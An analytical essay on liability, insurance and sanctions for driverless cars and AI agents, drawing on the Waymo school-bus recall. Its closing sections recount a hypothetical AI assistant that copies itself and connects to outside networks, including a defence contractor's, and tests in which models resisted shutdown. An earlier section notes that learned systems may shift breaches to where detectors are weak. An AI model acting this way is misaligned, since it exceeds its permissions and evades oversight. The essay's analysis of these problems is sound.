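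But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data that people do not use solely for work. If a robotaxi hits a van that a plumber uses only for work, the plumber can claim for a broken arm but not for the van. The directive also does not cover a blocked road if there is no injury or damage.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may be unable to use the new presumptions against a carmaker.

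National versions will also differ. The directive lets a company defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it. Whether the defence is available could decide a case about self-learning software, which can fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

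National law still mostly governs claims based on carelessness, such as a remote assistant's bad instruction. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

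### Paying the state instead of the victim

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that strict liability for crashes between driverless cars would do almost nothing to make the cars safer. In Shavell's model, every car drives itself, every crash involves two cars, and each side loses $25,000. Manufacturers compete on price, and buyers know how safe each car is.

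Suppose two people, A and B, own cars that come close enough to crash 50 times a year, with a 0.3 per cent chance of a crash each time. If A spends an extra $1,000 on a safer car, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent, which prevents 0.025 crashes. Since a crash costs the two sides $50,000 altogether, the safer car prevents $1,250 of expected harm and is worth buying. Whether A buys it depends on the rule:

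- With no liability, A bears only A's own loss of $25,000 in a crash. The safer car saves A 0.025 × $25,000 = $625, so A does not buy it.
- With ordinary strict liability, A pays for B's loss, but B also pays for A's. A still ends up $25,000 worse off, saves $625 and does not buy the safer car.
- With strict liability to the state, A bears A's own loss and pays the state another $25,000 for B's loss. The safer car now saves A $1,250, so A buys it. B faces the same costs and makes the same choice.

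The results are the same if manufacturers are liable, because they pass the cost on to buyers through a charge per mile. Shavell's rule also gives people the right incentive to limit their driving. If A drives another 1,000 miles, the expected harm is $750, but A would consider only $375 of it under either of the other two rules.

Shavell argues that making manufacturers pay for crashes would not make them build safer cars, because buyers who bear their own losses already demand some safety, and liability to the other side only replaces that pressure with an equal one. This argument depends heavily on buyers knowing how safe the cars are, and few people can compare two versions of driving software. If buyers can't tell a dangerous car from a safe one, a manufacturer that pays no damages has little reason to spend money on safety, and ordinary strict liability would make a real difference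 to safety.

Shavell's argument for strict liability over negligence is more robust. A court that applies negligence has to decide which precautions a company should have taken, such as whether sensors should detect black ice or how thoroughly to test a new material. Courts will misjudge many of these precautions and overlook others. Under strict liability, the company pays for every crash, so it has a reason to consider them all.

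The obvious objection is that injured people receive nothing from the other side. Shavell replies that they can insure themselves, which costs less than suing. That is reasonable for a dented car, but less so for a serious injury in a country where many people lack good health insurance. A lawmaker could keep the incentive and compensate people by having each manufacturer pay the other side $25,000 as usual and another $25,000 to the state.

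The rule also gives both sides a reason to hide a crash, since together they would save $50,000. Shavell thinks electronic records would prevent this. But Cruise had electronic records, and the authorities still had trouble getting the full story, so the state would need direct access to crash data.

Two other situations cause problems. If both cars belong to the same company, it bears both losses and pays the state for both, a total of $100,000 for a $50,000 crash. The company would then spend too much on preventing such crashes unless the law treated them differently. And if a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the rule, strictly applied, would make the pedestrian bear the injury and pay the state for the damage to the car, which few legislators would vote for. Shavell accepts that when one side suffers most of the harm, ordinary strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness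 may work tolerably well.

### What happens to human drivers' care

Driverless cars will share the road with human drivers for decades. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) uses game theory to study this mixture. In their model, a lawmaker first decides how strict to be with each kind of driver. A single manufacturer then decides how much to spend on sensors, which determine how carefully its cars drive. Finally, human drivers choose how careful to be, knowing whether the car they meet is driverless. Everyone weighs the burden of taking care against their share of the expected crash losses.

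Courts divide the loss according to how careful each side was compared with its legal standard. If *c* is a driver's level of care and *σ* is the standard, the driverless car's share (with A for the driverless car and H for the human) is:

*s*A = (*σ*A/*c*A) / (*σ*A/*c*A + *σ*H/*c*H)

If the driverless car and the human are held to the same standard and the car is twice as careful, the manufacturer pays one third of the loss. If the lawmaker then doubles the standard for driverless cars, the manufacturer pays half.

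Di and colleagues simulated this model with different proportions of driverless cars. As the proportion rose to about 70 per cent, the manufacturer made its cars more careful, and human drivers became less careful around them. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because someone else reduces their risk or pays for it. The overall crash rate still fell as driverless cars spread, so the human drivers' reduced care cancelled only part of the benefit.

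When the manufacturer cared mostly about saving money on sensors, its cars were less careful than the human drivers, and adding more of them made the roads more dangerous until they reached about 40 per cent of traffic. In the main simulation, the best policy was stricter with human drivers while they were in the majority and stricter with driverless cars once those passed half of traffic. When driverless cars were a minority, this policy led to slightly more crashes than equal standards did, because the lawmaker was minimising the total cost of crashes and precautions, not crashes alone.

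These percentages are not forecasts, because Di and colleagues chose the parameters partly to ensure that the model had a single solution, and their comparison with real crash rates was rough. For driverless cars, they divided Waymo's 25 collisions by the 9,359 times the software disengaged, counting each disengagement as a meeting with another vehicle. The fall in human care also follows largely from the model's assumptions that care is a burden to drivers and is less useful when the other car is careful. The study gives a reason to look for the effect in real traffic but does not measure it. If the effect is real, a law that made the manufacturer pay for every crash, whatever the human driver did, would probably make it worse.

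Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule called "manufacturer residual liability" to keep everyone careful. If the robot's operator is careless, the operator pays for the harm. If only the victim is careless, the victim bears the loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

In their model, the expected harm is:

(*wz*/*r*) × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

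Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much the victim does things that expose them to it, *x* and *y* are the operator's and victim's levels of care, *p* reflects the risk of an accident at those levels, and *L* is the loss. The manufacturer's research spending, *r*, is in the denominator because a better program makes every later use safer.

Suppose expected harm is inversely proportional to research spending, and $1 million of research would leave $100 million of harm. Then $5 million would leave $20 million of harm, $10 million would leave $10 million, and $20 million would leave $5 million. The total cost of research and harm is lowest, at $20 million, when the manufacturer spends $10 million on research. A manufacturer that pays for the harm will choose that amount, while one that pays nothing has no reason to spend so much. Operators and victims also take due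 care, because they pay nothing for the harm if they do. But because they pay nothing, they use the robot, or expose themselves to it, too much. The manufacturer can discourage operators from overuse by charging them for each mile or hour.

Guerra and colleagues say their rule improves on Shavell's because it compensates victims who took due care, which also gives them a reason to sue. But the rule depends on courts being able to tell whether people were careful. The manufacturer gains if the operator looks careless, and it often holds the logs. Applied strictly, the rule would have let Tesla pay nothing for the Key Largo crash, because the driver was looking for his phone. The victims could then have claimed only against him, and Tesla would have had no reason to improve how its system kept drivers attentive. Dividing the blame, as the jury did, seems better for cars that people are supposed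 to supervise.

The model excludes robots that need no human operator. For those robots, the rule would make the manufacturer strictly liable unless the victim was careless. This would suit robotaxis, because human drivers and pedestrians would still have a reason to take care around them.

### Companies that cannot pay

All these rules assume that the liable party can pay. The earlier start-up is judgment-proof, meaning that it could owe more than it has, because a crash would cause $5 million of harm and it has only $3 million. Suppose that spending $40,000 on better testing would cut the yearly chance of such a crash from 2 to 1 per cent. The testing would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but the start-up decides against it because it can lose only $3 million and so would save just $30,000.

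Bankruptcy causes a similar problem. Guerra and colleagues point out that liability can't deter a manufacturer that has gone out of business, but its robots may still be in use. They suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or having inspectors withdraw the robot's approval. For driverless cars, the second option seems fairer, because an owner may not know that software updates have stopped.

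The EU directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for people injured by products whose makers are insolvent. Such schemes help victims but do little to deter the companies that fail. If the rest of the industry funds the scheme, careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. The directive also lets a carmaker agree in advance not to recover damages from a small software supplier. This protects small suppliers from ruin but removes some of the pressure on them to avoid faulty code.

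Compulsory insurance is the usual way to ensure that companies can pay for the harm they cause. California has long required companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own assets. That amount would not have covered Cruise's $8 million settlement with the pedestrian its car dragged. A higher requirement would keep out some start-ups, but a company that no insurer will cover for a single serious injury is probably not ready for public roads.

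Britain uses insurance to pay victims quickly. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer that handles many claims can afford the experts needed to pursue the manufacturer, while someone with a minor injury cannot.

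### When premiums make cars safer

Insurance can either solve the start-up's problem or make it worse. If the insurer knows about the better testing and lowers the yearly premium by $50,000, the start-up gains by spending the $40,000. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the start-up saves nothing by testing, so it has even less incentive to test than it did without insurance, when its own $3 million was at stake. A deductible, the part of each claim that the company pays itself, restores some of the incentive. With a $1 million deductible, the testing would save the start-up $10,000, which is still less than the $40,000 it costs.

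Shavell is optimistic that premiums for driverless cars would reflect risk, because insurers could easily observe mileage and safety. Mileage is easy to observe, but safety is harder to judge, especially for a new company with few claims. At the rate Waymo reports, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would have about three injury crashes a year. A fleet twice as dangerous would have about seven, and an insurer could easily mistake the difference for bad luck.

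An insurer could detect the difference sooner by counting breaches. If those 100 cars each pass 200 traffic lights a day and run one in 100,000, they commit 73 red-light breaches a year. A fleet with double that rate would commit 146, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer could therefore base the premium partly on the number of breaches in the company's logs and refuse to cover a company that won't share them. It would still need audits, because the company could save money by leaving breaches out.

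Software can also make many cars crash at once, a risk that ordinary car insurance is not designed for. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 crash in a year. The insurer can expect about ten crashes and $1 million in claims. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars share a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes them all crash. The average annual cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer owes $100 million. It will probably charge more or limit its cover, and a limit brings back the judgment-proof problem for the largest disasters. A real fault would rarely cause so many crashes before somebody stopped the fleet, so an insurer could reasonably insist on the power to order a stop.

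Very large companies may not need an insurer. Alphabet can pay for Waymo's crashes itself, so it bears the full cost, but no outside insurer has to examine the software. Regulators then have to do the checking that an insurer would do for a start-up.

Some penalties lose their effect if an insurer pays them. California does not let insurers cover punitive damages, and many places apply a similar rule to fines. Without such a rule, a company could replace an unpredictable punishment with a regular premium, and the premium would deter the company only if it rose with the company's breaches.

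Insurers also have little reason to discourage breaches that do not lead to claims. For example, Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco probably cost insurers nothing.

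## How a sanction changes what the system does

When a car drives better after a fine, a lost permit or a higher insurance premium, the improvement usually comes from people at the company, who find the fault, change the software, test it and release it. Engineers can also build a penalty into the software's objective, so that options that break a rule score lower when the software selects the car's next action.

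### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In mid-September 2025, most of Waymo's fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. An Austin school official complained that the cars treated a bus "like a stop sign", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

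The repair took eight weeks:

- **22 September:** Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case, a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then went on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by a media report about Atlanta.
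- **30 October:** A Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** After testing the correction, Waymo installed it in stages across the fleet.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software.

This is quick for a car repair, but the cars kept driving throughout. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the fleet drives about two million miles a week, so it drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the last update. The recall changed nothing in the cars, but it gave NHTSA a date by which the fault should have been fixed.

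### Did the repair work?

Austin's school buses carry cameras, and the city mails a violation notice to the offending vehicle's registered owner. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported 19 violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August and 14 November. Austin ISD, the school district, complained in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road.

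Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair didn't work, because they all happened before Waymo had finished installing it and the cars involved may have had the old software. They are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

A violation is harder to excuse when it follows an earlier sanction. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo received its 20th citation for passing school buses on 1 December, two weeks after it had told Austin ISD that the problem was fixed.

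More violations followed in the new year. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the Austin violations, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

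The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped as it should and asked for help. The same breach now had a different cause, in the assistant's training or screen or in the decision to let one answer override a stop. There may have been several causes from the start. Waymo linked only 12 citations to its software fault, all from 25 September or later, while the district counted 19 violations from 19 August. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, months before the faulty release. (Reuters later gave six for Atlanta.)

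The NTSB also examined violations on 14 January and 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

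Both statements can be true because "most" is a share of incidents, and the period after the repair was much longer than the one before it. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the 25 school weeks after it, 60 per cent would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.2. The real figures are unavailable because NHTSA is keeping the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

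Waymo's claim, if accurate, is fairly strong evidence of improvement in Austin. The district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week in its letter. At that rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from late March to early November. Chance can't explain a drop from an expected 30 to none, but fewer trips near schools or less checking of the bus videos could. The November 2025 repair probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, since violations continued for four months after it.

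The fairest measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered one. It also asked for each car's software version at the time of an incident, video from 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, and a description of what remote assistants do. With those answers, NHTSA could compare violation rates before and after each software update.

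### What moved the company

The tickets can't have mattered much as a cost. Bot Mutiny puts them at $300 each, so 20 of them come to $6,000. By contrast, NHTSA warned in its information request that failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The tickets supplied evidence in the form of dated bus-camera video, which the district could send to Waymo, NHTSA and the press. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo about the district's 19 incidents, asking whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. NHTSA's question probably influenced that decision, but Waymo had begun correcting the software before the email, and its own monitoring had found the first case before NHTSA opened an investigation.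 It is impossible to say how much sooner the investigation made Waymo act.

Despite the pressure, Waymo flatly refused one demand from the district, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. By a rough calculation, stopping would have cost Waymo far more than the tickets did. If 200 cars each earn $20 an hour, stopping for eight hours a day, five days a week, costs $160,000 a week. Violations at the old rate cost $450 a week in tickets.

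Waymo had another reason to keep driving. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is believable, given that five people passed the bus on 12 January. But if the cars were still breaking the rule for reasons nobody had found, a pause at school hours would have protected children while Waymo looked for the causes. Six months later, after the freeway incursions, Waymo (2026) did restrict driving until it could identify the causes.

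Repairing one fault also does little to prevent the next. According to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026 for problems that included flooded roads, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles. Some of these faults are normal for a new technology. But the school-bus fault was a side effect of an update to the cars' predictions. To avoid such faults, a company has to test whether every release still follows the old rules, as well as whether the new feature works.

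### A penalty in the software's objective

The November correction changed a priority: the software no longer ranked "don't hold up the bus" above "stay stopped". Engineers can also make the software weigh a breach against everything else. In the simplest version, the system chooses whatever gives the highest value of:

*R* − *wN*

Here *R* is the reward, such as time saved, *N* is the number of breaches and *w* is a fixed penalty for each one. If a breach would add *g* to the reward, and the system's breach detector has probability *p* of registering it, the system breaks the rule whenever *g* is greater than *pw*. A company that compares its gain with the expected fine decides in the same way.

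Suppose a car earns one point for every second it saves. In 1,000 trips, it meets 100 red lights where crossing would save 20 seconds, ten where it would save 60 seconds and one, with a broken timer, where it would save 200 seconds. If the detector registers every breach, the results are:

| Penalty per breach | Red lights the car runs | Breaches per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | All of them | 111 |
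| 30 points | Those that save 60 or 200 seconds | 11 |
| 100 points | The one that saves 200 seconds | 1 |
| 250 points | None | 0 |

A fixed penalty guarantees at most that the system will consistently weigh the penalty against the delay, but it doesn't limit the number of breaches. If roadworks create 50 more waits of 200 seconds, a car with a penalty of 100 points runs 50 more red lights. If the detector catches only half of the breaches, the expected penalty falls to 50 points, and the car runs 11 red lights instead of one.

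A very large penalty doesn't work either, because almost any trip carries some risk of a breach. If a trip is worth 100 points and has a one in 10,000 chance of an unavoidable breach, any penalty above a million points makes staying in the depot the best choice.

A system that learns from experience, instead of calculating each option, can learn from a penalty only if the breach occurs in training and the detector registers it. If the training contains no school buses with extended stop arms, raising *w* does not change how the car behaves near one.

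### A ceiling on breaches

It is hard to know in advance which penalty will produce an acceptable number of breaches. In constrained learning, the designers choose the number and let the training process find the penalty. The system maximises *R* on condition that the average *N* is no higher than a ceiling *d*. A common method repeats two steps. The system first improves its behaviour under the current penalty, and the training program then adjusts the penalty:

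new *w* = *w* + *k*(*N* − *d*)

The penalty rises while breaches exceed the ceiling and falls when they are below it. The constant *k* sets how fast the penalty changes, and *w* never goes below zero.

With the same red lights, a ceiling of five breaches per 1,000 trips, *k* = 0.5 and a starting penalty of 10 points, the car runs all 111 lights. That is 106 over the ceiling, so the penalty rises by 53 points, to 63. The car then runs only one light, four below the ceiling, so the penalty falls to 61 and then 59. The 60-second lights are now worth running again, so breaches rise to 11 and the penalty goes back up to 62. It stays around 60, and breaches average five.

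If the training succeeds, the average number of registered breaches stays at or below the ceiling, but this is guaranteed only in conditions like those of the training. A ceiling is more useful to a regulator than a fixed penalty, because an acceptable breach rate is easier to judge than a number of points.

The ceiling of five breaches per 1,000 trips applies to an average, so a system can stay under it while always breaking a rule that rarely applies. A car that meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 500 could illegally pass every one and commit only two breaches per 1,000 trips. A separate ceiling for each rule, counted per encounter, would address this, but showing a breach rate below one in 1,000 for school buses would take 3,000 encounters without a breach, or 1.5 million trips. Simulated buses can make up the number, provided that they resemble real ones.

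The ceiling also applies only to the breaches that the detector registers. If it misses half of them, the penalty in the example rises to about 120 points, but the car actually commits ten breaches, twice the ceiling. Uneven errors are worse. If the detector works well by day and badly at night, the easiest way for the car to stay under the ceiling is to commit its breaches at night, and training will tend to produce that behavior.

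Finally, the system uses its allowed breaches where they gain it the most. In the example, the car always runs the light that saves 200 seconds. The method doesn't favor less dangerous breaches unless the designers count dangerous ones more heavily. Because the car ran 111 lights before the penalty became large enough to restrain it, the early training belongs in a simulator.

### When a machine treats the law as a price list

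In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey discuss such a system when its penalties come from the law. They build on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 advised people who wanted to understand the law to view it as a bad man would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. Most people obey many rules out of habit, conscience or fear of what others will think, so the law can work with remedies too small to deter someone who only weighs the legal consequences. A machine that minimises its expected legal costs has none of these motives. It will treat damages and fines as the price of an action and pay whenever the action is worth more.

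On this argument, lawmakers need to set sanctions at the right level, because nothing else restrains the system. A remedy that is set too low, or that victims seldom claim, makes breaking the rule worthwhile for the system. A human driver who learns that the police never watch a certain junction may still stop there, but the system in the red-light example would not.

In the school-bus case, this argument fits the car badly and the company much better. At $20 an hour, a minute saved is worth 33 cents, while the ticket costs $300 and a camera on the bus can prove the breach, so a system that weighed the two would have stopped. The cars passed the buses because of a faulty prediction, and later because of a wrong answer from a person, and a higher penalty in the software would correct neither error. The company's managers, however, could compare the cost of a few tickets with the cost of suspending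 service during school hours, whether or not they did.

Some critics of pricing would take certain rules out of the calculation and make them fixed limits. In 1984 the law professor Robert Cooter argued that officials should set a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. They should set a sanction, meaning a penalty that jumps sharply at a legal standard, when they know the right behaviour but can't easily measure the harm. A price suits the robotaxi in the bus stand because a city can estimate the delay. A sanction suits the school bus, where everybody knows that cars should wait but the harm from passing depends on whether a child steps out. To set a price there, someone would have to multiply the tiny probability of killing a child by the value of the child's life and build the answer into thousands of cars.

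Fixed limits still involve a trade-off, which defenders of weighted penalties say is only hidden. A car might have to pass a school bus because a police officer orders it to or because a fire is spreading towards the road. If the limit allows for such cases, someone has decided what outweighs it. That decision is written as an exception that outsiders can read and dispute, whereas in a learned objective it depends on how the penalty's weight happens to compare with the gain from breaking the rule.

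### Agents that reason about rules

Researchers have tried to give software agents an explicit representation of the rule, so that they can tell a prohibition from an ordinary cost. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) reviews these designs, most of which prevent breaches. NoA agents, for example, filter out any action that would violate a rule they have adopted. BOID ranks obligations against desires, and the designer makes the agent "selfish" or "socially responsible" by choosing which comes first. Nu-BDI agents may break rules, but they mark every step of a plan that would break one and prefer the plan with the least violation. Fagundes and colleagues built agents that factor in the cost of a violation and the chance of detection, as in the red-light example.

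Yan and colleagues add a language in which sanctions are separate from the rules they enforce. In their example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, a sanction rule fines her unless she is in an emergency. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes him if he doesn't. Separating sanctions from rules makes it possible to excuse a breach while still recognising it as one, and Bob's removal shows how the system can penalise a lax enforcer. Yan and colleagues applied the language to a production automation system, where the agents are parts of one factory. It would be harder to use between a regulator and a company with opposing interests.

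They also describe a general model of enforcement with five components. The first detects a regulated action, the second chooses a sanction, and the third applies it. The fourth checks whether the sanction worked, and the fifth rewrites the rules and sanctions based on the record. Traffic enforcement usually ends with the third step. Austin mailed its tickets, but it took until November 2026 for NHTSA to open an inquiry into whether the resulting repair had worked.

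### Changing the sanction while the system runs

Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz at Utrecht University study the fifth component. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a hypothetical road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The road's designer wants every car to get through within 35 minutes, but a car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes, so the rule defeats its purpose.

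The designer can relax the rule by applying it only in heavy traffic, by raising the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the trip to 30 minutes, or by ending the limit halfway. Dell'Anna and colleagues define relaxation as replacing a rule with one that forbids only some of the courses of events that the old one forbade. Strengthening is the reverse. The designer can also keep the rule and cut the fine to €5, so that more cars break the limit and arrive on time.

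Cutting the fine seems clearly worse in practice than raising the limit, though on paper the two have much the same effect. The careful cars still take 40 minutes, the others pay fines for doing what the designer wants, and everyone learns that the posted limit isn't the real one. Changing the fine makes more sense when the rule is right and too many cars ignore it.

In 2018 the three researchers gave only examples like this one, but they later tested the idea in a traffic simulator. In *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), their program records which rules the simulated cars obey, in which conditions, and whether the traffic as a whole meets its objectives. The program uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how events depend on one another, to learn from these records whether obeying a rule helps meet those objectives. It combines this with an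 estimate of the cars' preferences to predict which penalties would change their behaviour, and revises the sanctions accordingly. In the simulations it quickly found the best revisions.

The method is useful because it tests whether compliance serves a rule's purpose before raising the penalty for breaking it. Its result is harder to apply outside simulation. The method assumes rational agents that respond to a new sanction. Simulated cars can do so at once, but Waymo needed eight weeks to change its software for school buses. A city that adjusted its fines every week would mostly measure the effects of fines it had already replaced. Companies also need to know the penalty before they decide what to repair. Yearly revisions based on audited breach rates would be more realistic. The method could work much faster inside a company, where engineers can test hundreds of penalties in simulation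 before each release.

### Blocking the breach instead

All these methods leave the system able to break the rule, whereas prevention by design does not. A separate program can check each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and replace any that would break the rule with a safe one. This block applies however much the system would gain from a breach, and it works the first time a situation arises, without the system having to learn from earlier breaches. A block on moving while a bus's stop arm is out would probably have prevented the fault of September 2025, because the cars had already stopped for the buses before their software set them moving again.

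Dell'Anna and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, say the drawback of such blocks is lost autonomy. For a driverless car, how much this matters depends on how often the rule is wrong for the situation. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week, and one in 50,000 has a stuck stop arm. An absolute block would strand about ten cars a year until help came, which is worth it to keep every other car behind the stop arm. An absolute block would work badly for solid white lines, because cars need to cross them to pass broken-down lorries, which are far more common than stuck stop arms.

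A block also doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the stop arm, and somebody can usually lift the block, as the remote assistant did on 12 January with a one-word answer. For school buses, the car could require a second assistant to look at the video before it moves, or refuse to move while its own cameras still show an extended stop arm. Either rule would mean some waiting at a bus with a broken arm, but either could have caught the assistant's wrong answer.

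## Sanctioning AI agents directly

Sanctioning the software itself is more plausible for AI agents than for driverless cars, where it would make little sense because a driving program owns nothing that a court could take. AI agents are programs built around a large language model that break a task, such as planning an event, into steps and carry them out with tools such as email or a payment account.

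*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will have to sanction AI agents as well as the people behind them. An agent that plans a poetry reading chooses the venue, the guests and the date, and usually nobody reviews each choice. Its goals also differ from what anyone intended, because they come from a mixture of training examples, rewards, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent encounters as it works. The owner could check every step, but then there would be little point in using an agent. Liability for owners therefore prevents only the harm that owners could have prevented with reasonable effort.

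Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart should be liable if it could easily have screened out or stopped the killer, but a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would not deter the one person who could simply have decided not to kill. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can retrain a model or take away its tools, and Wal-Mart has no comparable control over its employees. Holding developers liable can therefore change an agent's behavior more than holding employers liable can change an employee's.

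The argument assumes that an agent will behave differently if a sanction makes its goal harder to reach. A "goal" here is an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, so the agent need not be conscious or fear anything. As evidence, Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already find another way when a tool is missing or the hardware is slow. This is weak support, because slow hardware interferes with the task itself and a fine may not. The researchers have also put a simulation online in which language models face changing legal penalties.

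### Which agent did it?

Before a court can sanction an agent, it has to know which one committed the breach. In the opening example of *How to Count AIs*, somebody lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Together they connect the house to other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

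Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each action to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who is behind an account. "Thick" identity sorts models, copies and helpers into units that each have stable goals, so that a sanction falls on the unit that caused the harm.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are content as long as one of them succeeds. Punishing either twin alone is useless, because the other can carry on and hold the money for both. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

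Copies of a model raise the same question, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings. The answer may also differ between models. In tests by Palisade Research, models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Some models may therefore treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves.

### A corporation that software runs

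Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. Humans own it and must register as its owners, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued.

The owner gives one agent, the manager, a secret digital key. An action legally counts as the A-corp's only if it is signed with that key or with a more limited token that the manager has issued to a helper. One copy of an assistant might get a token to inspect network settings, and another a token to spend up to $100. Investigators can trace the signatures from an action back to the A-corp and its owner, which gives thin identity. The A-corp also can't escape liability by arguing that a helper exceeded its authority.

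Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone having to work out the agents' goals. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money, permissions and above all computing power, all of which the A-corp holds. If a court takes some of these as damages, the agents in charge can achieve less. A manager that shares its key with an agent whose goals differ may lose everything, so it has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and stop operating. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to take precautions against fines.

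The thin half of this seems workable, since companies already use keys and limited tokens to control who can do what on their systems. The thick half is much more speculative. An agent whose only task is to book a flight finishes long before any court hears a case, so it may have nothing to lose from a fine that the A-corp pays next year. Competition between A-corps also favours whatever makes money, so if the authorities discover few breaches, A-corps that break the law undetected will grow too.

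### Would it let people off?

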